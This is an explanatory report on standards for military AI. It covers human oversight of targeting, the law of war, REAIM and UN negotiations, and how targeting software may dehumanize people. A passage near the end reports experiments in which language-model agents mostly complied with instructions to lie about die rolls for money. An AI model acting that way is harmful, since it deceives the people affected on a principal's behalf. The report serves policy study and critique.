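# Standards for designing, testing and using military AI with human oversight and without dehumanizing its victims

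## What these standards cover and who sets them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, propose targets, estimate how many civilians an attack would harm and, in some weapons, carry out the attack. Standards for military AI are the requirements that governments, engineering bodies and buyers set for these systems. They cover how people design and test a system, who must approve it, and how troops may use it. Most are meant to ensure that people make the decisions about using force and that those under attack are treated as human beings rather than as mere data.

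The subject grew out of the debate on "killer robots." For more than a decade, diplomats talked almost entirely about weapons that attack on their own. Software that only advises has many more military uses, but Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) note in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that it has drawn comparable attention more recently.

### One strike, stage by stage

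Suppose an army is hunting a rocket launcher that fires from the edge of a town and then drives away. Drones film the roads, satellites photograph the area and receivers pick up phone signals. No staff could review all this data, so recognition software searches it for anything that fits a target profile, the set of measurable features that the system treats as marking a target. Here the profile might be a truck of a certain length, with a rail on its bed, close to a launch site within minutes of a launch. When the software finds a match, it produces a nomination, which is a proposal that the army consider that truck as a target.

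A reviewer, who must examine each nomination before anyone can approve it, then compares it with other evidence. A language model may have summarised the intelligence reports, in which case the reviewer may be checking one program's output against another program's summary of the same data. Next a commander, often with a legal adviser, decides whether to attack, when and with what weapon. Software can recommend the weapon and estimate how many people are nearby. During the attack, a crew may aim and fire, or a munition with its own recognition software may steer itself to the truck. Finally, in damage assessment, analysts study new footage to establish what the strike hit and whom it hurt. Mistakes at this stage can affect later nominations. If analysts record a farmer's truck as a destroyed launcher, for example, that record may help to train the next version of the software.

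Some systems already span several of these stages. According to *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), US forces attacking Iran in 2026 reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. The briefing also describes Project ASGARD, a British prototype that its promoters presented at a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia as cutting the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes.

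In the rocket-launcher case, the software is a decision-support system because it analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but a person still approves the strike. An autonomous weapon system, once someone activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention in those steps. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian organisation whose mandate comes from the law of war, made much the same distinction in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019). It reasoned that a system built for analysis is in effect an autonomous weapon if it directly initiates an attack.

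Autonomy does not require AI. The ICRC pointed to air-defence systems whose autonomous modes generally run on simple rule-based software, while many military robots use AI only to navigate. The same recognition software can be used in a weapon that attacks on its own or in a system that nominates targets for a person to approve, so an inspector could not always tell the two apart from the code alone. They differ in what people do between the nomination and the attack. This difference is fragile because an army can formally keep the approval step but give the reviewer no time to use it. Human Rights Watch therefore asks states to ensure that life-and-death decisions do not become automated in practice while people still formally make them.

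### The law that governs every strike

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how parties may fight, whatever their reasons. It applies to AI as it does to artillery. Its rules bind people, and the ICRC insists that those who plan and carry out attacks cannot hand their legal judgements over to a machine. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, including enemy fighters, and never civilians or civilian objects. They may target an enemy launcher but not a farmer's truck of the same length, even if the software gives the truck a high score.

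Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, destroying a rocket launcher that has run out of rockets would be very hard to justify while it stands beneath a block of flats where forty families are asleep. The law has no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. It requires the commander to make a judgement before the attack, based on what they expect at that time.

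Precautions in attack are steps that reduce the risk to civilians. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and timing to limit civilian harm. For example, a commander who knows that a launcher near civilians will leave at dawn along an empty road should normally wait and attack it there.

What counts as feasible depends on the circumstances at the time, and fast software makes that harder to judge. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use a lack of time for checking as an excuse if it adopted a method that shortened that time. This is an advocate's reading of the law, and armies will reply that targets can drive away while they are being checked. The argument still seems sound when the attacker created the hurry, but in a real operation it would be hard to separate that from hurry the enemy imposed.

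The law protects civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects wounded and sick fighters who have stopped fighting, those who surrender, and prisoners. A soldier who was a lawful target gains this protection the moment he drops his rifle and raises his hands. A target profile based only on a uniform, a heat signature or a month of phone records would not register this change. Fighters still in action remain lawful targets, but they have some protection, for example against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and against orders to take no prisoners.

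Joris and colleagues, who work for the rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, argue that human rights law continues to apply in wartime and covers the mass surveillance and biometric registration that armies use to build training data and target lists. On that view, a standard also has to protect people whose data enters a system long before any strike, most of whom will never be attacked.

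### What "human-centred" means

The phrase "human-centred" appears throughout the diplomacy of military AI, usually without a definition. The ICRC used it in the subtitle of its 2019 paper, which notes that the US Department of Defense had already called for "human-centered" adoption of AI in its 2018 strategy. The ICRC's approach starts from people's duties and what they need to fulfil them. Its main recommendation was that people should keep control of tasks, and use their own judgement in decisions, that could gravely affect someone's life. In the ICRC's view, AI should serve and augment the people who decide, and may have to inform them at "human speed" even when it could go faster.

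When the law blog Opinio Juris carried the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Armed Conflict* (2020), the wording had become "human-centred, and humanity-centred". The phrase is useful because it covers two separate concerns.

One kind of standard requires that the commander who decides on an attack know enough about the target and the system, have time to think, and have the practical power to stop the attack. The grounds for this are mainly legal. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions all call for judgements in context, and someone has to be in a position to make them.

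Another concern is about the person who is harmed. The ICRC foresaw an increasing "personalization of warfare", in which software combines sensor data, communications, social media and biometrics to determine an individual's status and whether that person can be targeted. Better accuracy would not settle this concern. The ICRC quoted Google's observation that in some sensitive contexts society will want a human to make the final decision however accurate the system is, and that full delegation may fairly seem "an affront to human dignity". Campaigners use the term "digital dehumanization" for reducing people to data that others then use to make decisions that harm them.

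An armed force can address human oversight without addressing dehumanization, and vice versa. A commander might have a full day to decide, a thorough file and a working stop button, but still know the target only as a number with a risk score. Requirements on time and authority do nothing to change that. Another commander might see the target's name, face and family but have only eight seconds to decide, a problem that requirements on how the screen presents people do little to solve.

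The governments that endorsed the Blueprint for Action, which came out of a 2024 summit in Seoul, agreed that military AI should be ethical and human-centric and that responsibility can never pass to machines. The Blueprint's principles deal mainly with the responsibility, accountability and involvement of the people who make decisions, and less with the people military AI is used against.

These standards do not oppose AI in war. The ICRC accepts that decision-support systems may help people make better decisions and reduce the risk to civilians, but warns that these systems may also lead to worse decisions. Human Rights Watch goes much further and wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards exist.

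### Kinds of standard, and how far each one binds

| Kind | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty law | Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) | States that have joined; many of its rules also bind the rest as custom |
| UN General Assembly resolution | Resolution 80/58 (2025) | No state directly, though it can start talks and commission reports |
| Political declaration | The Seoul Blueprint for Action (2024) | Nobody in law; endorsing states risk embarrassment |
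| National directive | A defence ministry's policy on autonomy in weapons | That state's own forces and officials, until the ministry changes it |
| Technical standard | IEEE 7007 (2021) | Nobody, until a law, directive or contract requires it |
| Contract term | A buyer's right to audit a supplier's system | The buyer and the supplier |

The strongest instruments are also the most general. The 1977 protocol does not mention software, and no treaty specifically regulates military AI. CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Joris and colleagues suggest building on civilian law such as the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Those texts offer tested language on transparency and oversight,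 but the EU act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and the convention leaves out national defence, so a state would have to choose to apply their rules to military AI.

Political declarations are quicker to agree on than treaties, but Human Rights Watch warns that their abstract language of "responsibility" can obscure duties states already have under binding law. A government that promises to use AI responsibly may appear to be making a concession when it has promised less than the Geneva Conventions require.

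IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, published technical standard 7007 in 2021 as an ontology for ethically driven robotics and automation systems. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of defined concepts, and the logical relations between them, that engineers and software can share. IEEE 7007 covers norms and ethical principles, privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations. If a ministry, a supplier and a test team all mean the same thing by "violation" or "accountable agent", they can at least check whether a system meets a requirement that contains those words. They cannot use the vocabulary to decide how much civilian harm is excessive. The standard applies to robotics in general and has no special rules for weapons.

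Contracts can turn general principles into duties for a named company. For example, a contract could specify an acceptable error rate where a declaration mentions only reliability. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello lists what a state should settle when it buys military AI: due diligence, the ability to audit the system, communication about incidents, red lines and secure decommissioning. She also warns that a state that imports a system can become dependent on its supplier. The weakness of contracts is that the buyer and seller owe these duties to each other, not to the family of someone killed in a mistaken strike.

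### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) process to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to include companies and researchers alongside governments. The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action, and the second produced the Seoul Blueprint. The third met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. REAIM (2026) declared in its outcome document, Pathways to Action, that it was time to put the earlier principles into practice. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, which carried Reuters reporting, the document's 20 principles include human responsibility over AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, robust testing and training for operators. States are also to share information on their national oversight "where consistent with national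 security", and each state decides for itself when that condition is met.

Support has shrunk as the texts have moved towards practice. More than 50 countries endorsed the first REAIM outcome document and more than 60 the second, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states present signed the third on the day. By July, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed 45, including the United Kingdom, France, Ukraine and South Korea. It is the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China has endorsed. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. Kenya will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. The United States has meanwhile suspended work on its own Political Declaration on military AI, which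 had won considerable support among like-minded states.

### Resolution 80/58 and the June 2026 exchanges

Unlike REAIM, the United Nations offers a forum open to every state. In 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, and he published them in a report in June 2025. Resolution 80/58, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025, convened three days of informal exchanges on that report. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution contains no design or testing rules for military systems.

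That meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Participants discussed options ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill, as Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. They reached no consensus on any of these options, and Russia opposed all binding measures, but they largely agreed that talks should continue. Just Security found that most states wanted a new UN process open to all, with a working group as the obvious form. China supported a new process. The United States did not attend, having argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty.

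Joris and colleagues add that Israel and most of the big technology companies in the field took no active part either. The agenda included only one hour on existing and emerging rules. So the states and firms with the most operational experience of these systems contributed least to a discussion of how to govern them, and the UN will have to get their agreement later or make any standard that follows work without it.

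In early November 2026 the Korean Culture and Information Service announced, in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), that the UN had adopted South Korea and the Netherlands' joint resolution for the third year running. The date suggests a vote in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, whose texts normally go to the full Assembly in December.

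## How a targeting system can dehumanize people

In psychology, dehumanization is a way of perceiving the victim. In an influential 2006 account, Nick Haslam described two forms of it. People can liken others to animals by denying them qualities that set humans apart from other species, such as reason, self-control and moral sense, as propaganda does when it calls people vermin. They can also liken others to objects or machines by denying them warmth, feeling, individuality and a will of their own. An analyst can do this without hostility, by thinking of a man only as a phone number with a risk score.

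Albert Bandura, another psychologist, tried to explain how ordinary people can do serious harm, with or without computers, and still think well of themselves. He proposed that eight mental habits, together called moral disengagement, switch off the self-reproach that would normally stop them. One is dehumanizing the victim. People also shift responsibility onto whoever gave the order, spread it across a group until nobody has much of it, and ignore or play down the consequences.

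Campaigners use the term "digital dehumanization" for a process, which doesn't require anyone involved to think less of the people it affects. *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), a paper from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, places exam grading, loan refusals and welfare-fraud flags on the same scale as these weapons, with the weapons at the severe end. It accepts that automated decisions about people are not always a problem. This is awkward for anyone drafting a standard, because armies have always reduced people to data to some degree, including when they identify soldiers by uniform. A rule against doing so would forbid either most of warfare or nothing.

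The complaint that targeting systems dehumanize people can mean two things. The first is that killing a person because they match a pattern wrongs them, whatever anyone involved thinks or feels. This is an argument about dignity, which no experiment can settle. The second is that these systems change the people who work with them, so that they kill with less thought. Researchers can test this claim, and inspectors can look for signs of it. The change might happen in four ways: the system reduces a person to a score or category, it keeps operators away from the effects of what they do, it spreads responsibility until nobody feels it, or it produces so many targets that killing becomes routine.

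### A person reduced to a score

Suppose the army hunting the rocket launcher also wants to find the crew. Its software scores every phone in the town from 0 to 100 on how closely its calls and movements resemble those of known crew members. A local mechanic scores 87. He has phoned two of the crew because they bring him their family cars. He also drives out of town at odd hours to recover breakdowns, and he switches his phone off at night. The score leaves out these reasons, so on a list he looks the same as a rocket loader who scores 87.

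In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz, who study the ethics of war, describe why targeting systems that learn from examples can dehumanize people. Such a system processes an image as an array of numbers for brightness and colour. In training, it learns which features best separate one labelled category from another, and it then outputs a category with a percentage of confidence. Renic and Schwarz stress that the result is always an approximation, and that a person may match a category for reasons that have little to do with who they are or what they intend.

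Renic and Schwarz's evidence that this affects the people who do the targeting comes from the US drone programme. An American intelligence source told The Intercept in 2015 that the people the special operations community hunted became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", a selector being an identifier such as a phone number. After a while, he said, analysts stopped using the target's name. He thought this dehumanized people before anyone had considered whether the kill was legitimate. This is one anonymous man's account, and Renic and Schwarz add in a note that such dehumanization worked mainly at the level of policy. Many accounts of drone crews describe intimacy with the target and psychological strain.

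Experiments have only partly addressed this question. *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions by altering the appearance of interaction* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people treat others worse when a filter blurs the others' faces. In one task, the Dictator Game, players decided how to split money with a partner who had no say. They kept more for themselves when the partner's face was blurred, including in a version played over a live video call. According to Nautilus, a second task that involved giving to charity produced mixed results. The finding is suggestive, but the stakes were small sums of money, and players could still see that a blurred partner was a person. Nobody seems to have run the more direct experiment, which would show reviewers the same target once as a score and once as a file about a human being, and compare how often they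 approve the attack.

An army could run that comparison on its own staff. If reviewers are relying on the score instead of the evidence, they will approve someone who scored 87 on thin evidence about as often as someone who scored 87 on strong evidence. This overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Another sign would be that reviewers can give only the score or the category when asked to describe a person they have just approved for attack. It would also be worrying if names stayed on the list after the people had surrendered or left the fighting, because then nobody is treating them as people whose conduct can change.

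### Operators at a distance from the effects

People have long thought that distance makes cruelty easier. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* cites the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who thought it hard to harm a person we touch, easier if we see them only from far away, and easiest if we neither see nor hear them. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s found a similar pattern. He ordered participants to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the man was in another room, 65% of participants gave the maximum shock. This fell to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when participants had to press his hand onto the shock plate.

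A more recent line of experiments uses insects. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026), Katz, McManus and colleagues told students that they were testing a machine that crushed ladybugs. The machine only made a noise, and no ladybugs died. Each student had to kill at least two and could kill up to ten. Half sat two feet from the machine, while the others operated it from another room and watched on a screen. The researchers excluded ten students who had seen through the trick and analysed the results of the other 205.

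The remote group felt less bad about killing the insects, averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative emotion against 5.91 for the group beside the machine. They also killed slightly more, 4.96 insects beyond the minimum against 4.37, but that difference could easily be chance. An earlier study with the same machine found significantly more killing at a distance but no significant difference in feelings. Katz and colleagues found that students who felt less bad killed more, but they measured the feelings afterwards, so it is unclear which came first. They also caution that crushing insects in a laboratory is not equivalent to killing in war.

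There is little evidence from serving operators. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites a US Air Force study in which 4% of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with estimates of 12 to 17% for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. The difference is consistent with remote killing being less distressing, but the drone operators were also not being shot at, which would lower their risk anyway, and the figures don't measure how readily either group killed. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields and their impact on military personnel's mental health*, a recent review, reports "preliminary evidence" that operators who carry out strikes have more moral distress and burnout than those who only watch, so at least some operators are troubled by what they do.

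Findings about drone crews may not apply to the people who approve target nominations. A crew can follow a man for weeks and see him take his children to school, and Katz and colleagues suggest that watching someone for so long might change how an operator sees an enemy. A reviewer working through a list may see a row of data for each person and never learn what happened to them. The reviewer could be much closer to the battlefield than the pilot, but a standard should focus on how much each of them knows about the people they are helping to kill.

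An inspector can easily check whether the people who approve strikes know their effects. A week after a series of strikes, the inspector can ask them what each strike hit, who died and whether anyone had expected those deaths. If most of them don't know, they are working at a distance from the effects, even if their office is in the same town. The inspector can also check whether anyone compares the civilian harm that staff predicted with what investigators later found, and reports the result to the staff who made the prediction.

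Asking operators about their attitudes would be less useful, because questionnaire answers are an unreliable guide to what people will do at the controls. In *Simulating Moral Actions* (Francis, Terbeck and colleagues, 2017), people faced moral dilemmas in virtual reality, in some cases with a device that let them feel the physical force of their action. They chose the "utilitarian" option, harming one person to save a greater number, more often than people who answered a questionnaire.

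### Responsibility that nobody feels

Many people contribute to the decision to kill the mechanic, and each can truthfully point to someone else who shares responsibility for it. Engineers trained the model, and an intelligence officer chose which known crew members it should learn from. Somebody else decided that scores above 80 deserved attention. A reviewer passed the file on because the commander would make the final decision, and the commander approved it because the reviewer had already checked it.

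Renic and Schwarz connect this with the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who asked in 1973 what weakens people's normal inhibitions against mass violence. One of his answers was authorization. When a legitimate authority orders or tacitly approves an act, people become readier to condone it and defer to the authority instead of judging for themselves. Renic and Schwarz argue that software can have a similar effect without any formal authority, because it seems neutral and its users rarely understand it well enough to object.

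*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment with soldiers that supports part of this. Thirty-six cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. They had either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with a recommendation from an AI. They attacked 96% of the time when the case for attacking was clear, 2% when the case against it was clear, and 60% in the moral dilemmas. After each decision they rated their own responsibility from −100 to 100. The average was 75.2 when they decided alone and 69.1 with the AI. Time pressure also lowered the average rating, from 73.3 to 70.8.

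These shifts are modest on a 200-point scale, and neither the AI nor the time limit had a reported effect on how often participants attacked. In a related experiment by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the AI was either aggressive or conservative, and its advice did change cadets' decisions in morally hard cases. Cadets reported feeling less responsible with both versions. But an indirect measure of their sense of control rose in those cases, so what people report about their responsibility may be only part of what they experience.

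Acting through a machine does not necessarily make people feel less responsible for harm. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants could earn a little money by ordering a real, mildly painful shock to another person. A human pressed the button for them in some rounds and a robot did in others. Participants did not order significantly more shocks through the robot, and they felt about equally responsible, 82% with the robot and 81% with the human. When they only passed on an order from the experimenter, felt responsibility dropped to 56%.

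Part of that drop is reasonable, since the participants who relayed orders had not chosen them, but it still matters for targeting. A commander who picks a target and sends a robot resembles the participants who felt responsible. A reviewer who forwards the software's nominations is more like those who relayed orders, although the reviewer, unlike them, is supposed to be free to refuse.

How people give instructions to a machine also seems to affect how honest they are. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to write exact rules for a machine that reported for them, about 75% were. About half were honest when they trained the machine by choosing a set of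 example data, and about 15% were when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study with 801 people gave almost the same results.

The experiment measured cheating for pennies, so its percentages can't be assumed to apply to killing. But commanders may well have a control similar to the experiment's dial. An officer who lowers a threshold from 80 to 70 may add hundreds of people to a target list without having to say that any one of them should die. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview *Tempted to cheat?*, Köbis argued that interfaces should make it harder for people to hide behind the machine.

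Other results are mixed. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* found that people who involved an AI in dividing money gave the recipient significantly less, and that those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. These people chose to involve the AI, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation could make people more cooperative in a game about avoiding a shared loss. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army research paper, found that image-recognition software made no significant difference to whether people chose to shoot in fairly simple situations where they trusted their own eyes. Targets nominated from months of phone data are a harder case, because reviewers have no direct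 view to rely on.

An investigator who suspects that nobody took responsibility for attacking the mechanic can interview everyone in the chain separately and ask who made the decision. If six people name six different colleagues, or name the system, nobody was effectively in charge. It is also a warning sign if nobody can recall personally stopping a target nomination.

### Killing made routine by volume

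In a ten-hour shift, a reviewer has half an hour for each of 20 target nominations, but only one minute for each of 600. The law is the same in both cases, but at one minute each, the reviewer's job becomes more like routine sorting.

Kelman used the term "routinization" for breaking violence into repeated tasks. Routinization removes the decisions at which someone might have moral doubts, and keeps people's attention on doing the task well instead of on its purpose. It is central to Renic and Schwarz's argument about systematic killing. They argue that some of the worst violence in history was dispassionate, and worked by sorting people into categories and processing them. They agree with defenders of autonomous weapons that rage and hatred drive soldiers to atrocities, but consider this too narrow an account of human misconduct.

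Renic and Schwarz's examples of systematized violence run from the Boer War, in which British forces organised drives across the country "like a sporting shoot" with a weekly tally, through the Nazi camps to the Vietnam War, in which American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. This measure rewarded units for killing people and for counting them as enemies afterwards. Renic and Schwarz explicitly deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. They place systematization on a spectrum and consider some of it ordinary and harmless.

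The drone programme is their most recent case. Officials first justified it as a way to target confirmed terrorists at the highest level, but according to one journalist it ended up killing "a never-ending stream of nobodies". President Obama later said the machinery had become too easy to use, and he had needed to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice".

This history is good evidence that large organisations can make killing routine. It is weaker evidence against autonomous weapons in particular, because people ran all of these systems and carried out most of the killings. If Renic and Schwarz are right about the causes, an army could have the same problem with a decision-support system, even if a person approved every strike.

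There is little laboratory evidence on how routine affects killing. A 2012 study by Martens and Kosloff, described in The Psychologist, found that participants' killing escalated as they continued a bug-killing task. The researchers hoped the work would raise useful questions about how people kill other people. The participants may have gone numb, but excitement or a feeling of power could also explain the escalation.

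In 2021 a US general, John Murray, asked whether any human could pick targets out of a drone swarm and make 100 individual decisions in time. Automating those decisions seems sensible when the targets are unmanned machines flying at a ship. The moral worry is that an army could target people at a pace suited to incoming drones.

If reviewing nominations has become routine, the records should show that as the number of nominations rises, reviewers spend less time on each and reject fewer of them. Lower rejection rates might just mean that the software has improved, so an army would have to mix in nominations it knows to be wrong and see whether reviewers still catch them. Signs that need no statistics can include officers starting to set daily quotas, or approving attacks on people they would have considered too minor six months earlier.

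### The dignity argument

Campaigners also argue that some targeting systems wrong their victims even if every operator stays thoughtful. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons violate the principle that every person has inherent worth, because they kill without being able to understand the value of a life and rely on algorithms that reduce people to data points. The report therefore calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and any that operate without meaningful human control.

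In 2021, the ICRC similarly recommended that states rule out autonomous weapons designed or used to attack human beings. Stop Killer Robots draws on the ICRC's observation that with such weapons the victim triggers the strike, not the user. The user does not know exactly whom the weapon will kill, or where and when. Christof Heyns, who warned about such weapons in 2013 as the UN's expert on unlawful killings, said that the person targeted has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy".

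All of these arguments are about how someone comes to be killed, so they would apply even to a weapon that only ever hit lawful targets. This makes them hard to rebut with accuracy figures. An obvious reply is that war already shows little respect for dignity.

### Bombs, hateful soldiers and calm machines

Renic and Schwarz argue that an autonomous weapon is morally worse than a remotely piloted drone because of its targeting process. They acknowledge that the two can carry identical payloads and leave identical bodies. But in their view, people should not be prey to systems that cannot weigh whether those people are morally liable to attack.

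This argument works reasonably well against the drone comparison, since a pilot can at least look and hold fire. It works less well against artillery, because a gunner who shells a set of coordinates has never assessed the worth of anyone there, and few people think that artillery violates dignity in some special way. The best defence is probably that somebody did consider the place and who was in it or might be nearby, because the law requires that before an attack. If dignity demands this kind of consideration, a weapon that searches a wide area for days is worse than one that a commander fires at a known column two minutes away. A decision-support system whose reviewers have eight seconds per name is also nearly as bad as the wide-ranging weapon, and formal human approval does little to fix that.

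A soldier who hates his enemy may torture prisoners or burn villages, and it would be odd to say that he honours his victims' dignity because he is human. Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police violate rights, sometimes egregiously. It replies that people can also uphold rights, and can understand and face the consequences when they do not, whereas machines can do neither. That is true, but the possibility of mercy does little for the victims of a soldier who shows none. If machines did commit fewer massacres, civilians would have good reason to prefer them. Anyone who puts dignity first has to say how many extra deaths it would justify.

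Defenders of autonomous weapons think that the trade would not arise, because machines would behave better than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that they can operate without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement or lead to anger. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that such weapons, if properly designed, tested and used, could improve compliance with the law of war. Human error is a real problem, and a note in Renic and Schwarz's article cites a finding that close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from people misidentifying targets.

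However, misidentification is usually a mistake and not a crime of passion, and better sensors could reduce it while people keep the decision. As for abuse, a machine will not take revenge, but it may not refuse a criminal order either, so an army that removes soldiers from the process because they might act in anger also loses those who would have refused. In the dice experiments described above, human and machine agents also received written instructions. About half of the humans refused to cheat outright for their principal, even though refusing cost them money. The machines overwhelmingly complied, though they ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since replaced. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

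A targeting system that feels no emotion is probably safer when the government using it wants to obey the law, and more dangerous when it does not. A standard for a law-abiding government still has to address killing that has become a cold routine, because this can happen without bad intentions.

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar on the other side of the debate, argues that autonomous weapons do not decide anything because they only execute targeting rules that humans have programmed. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, since engineers train modern systems on data instead of writing out each rule. But if Heller is even partly right, the people who choose the training data, the target profile and the threshold are deciding whom to kill, and an army can require them to sign for those decisions.

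The table lists a duty of this kind for each mechanism. An inspector can check the middle columns without first settling the argument about dignity.

| Mechanism | A requirement that addresses it | Evidence of compliance | What no requirement can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reduced to a score or category | Reviewers see the evidence behind the score, including anything that counts against it, and write in plain words why this person may be attacked | In tests, approval rates change when the evidence changes and the score stays the same; written reasons refer to the person's conduct | Whether the reviewer privately thinks of the target as a human being; facts about the target that nobody collected |
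| Operators distanced from the effects | Everyone who approved a strike receives its damage assessment, including deaths and injuries among civilians | Staff can describe the results of strikes they approved; records compare predicted with actual harm | Regret; harm that the assessment itself missed |
| Responsibility spread until nobody feels it | One named person answers for each decision, including the choice of target profile and threshold, and has the power to refuse | In separate interviews, staff name the same decision-maker; records show refusals that cost nobody their career | The feeling of responsibility, which a signature does not guarantee |
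| Killing made routine by volume | A limit on nominations per reviewer per shift, with no quotas for approvals or strikes | Time per nomination and detection of planted errors hold steady as the workload grows | A long war with many lawful targets, in which killing becomes routine even at a careful pace |

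## Deciding what the system may be used for

Before a defence ministry writes a specification or asks for bids, it has to decide what its forces may use the new system for. The data engineers collect, the mistakes testers look for and the number of reviewers the army needs all depend on this choice. Refusing a use is also easiest at this point, because nobody has yet spent money on it or come to rely on it.

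### The invented case

Suppose the army that was hunting the rocket launcher decides to buy a tool to help it find targets. It is fighting an armed group in and around a town of 100,000 people. The tool would search drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, and flag vehicles and buildings as possible military objectives. A reviewer would examine each of these nominations, and a commander would approve or refuse it. The tool would not be connected to any weapon, so it is a decision-support system.

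While officials are still drafting the plan, the intelligence staff propose that the tool also score people, using phone records, faces and movements, and flag those who seem to belong to the armed group. They point out that the group can replace a truck in a week but not an experienced rocket crew, and that analysts already draw up lists of suspected members by hand, slowly and with their own prejudices. If the ministry agrees, the mechanic who scored 87 will be nominated as a target.

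A sensor can recognize a truck-mounted launcher by its appearance, whoever is driving, but no sensor can see whether a person belongs to an armed group, and lawyers disagree about what counts as membership. The ICRC has long held that armies may attack as members only those whose continuing role is to fight, which excludes the group's recruiters, cooks and bookkeepers. Some states, including the United States, count more people as members. Engineers who label the training data would have to choose one of these views, and commanders would then apply it to every person the system flags, perhaps without knowing that anyone had made a choice.

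### Banning autonomous attacks on people

States have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), mostly in a Group of Governmental Experts. The CCW is a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted words echo the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel landmines.

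The ICRC's main reason is that it finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them.

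According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), Stop Killer Robots wants the same ban to also cover any autonomous weapon that people cannot meaningfully control, and wants restrictions on the rest. Before the November conference, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International joined it in calling for a treaty. The three cited the risks of unlawful killing, indiscriminate attack and algorithmic bias, and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Campaigners also make the dignity argument, which would hold even if the weapons never made a mistake.

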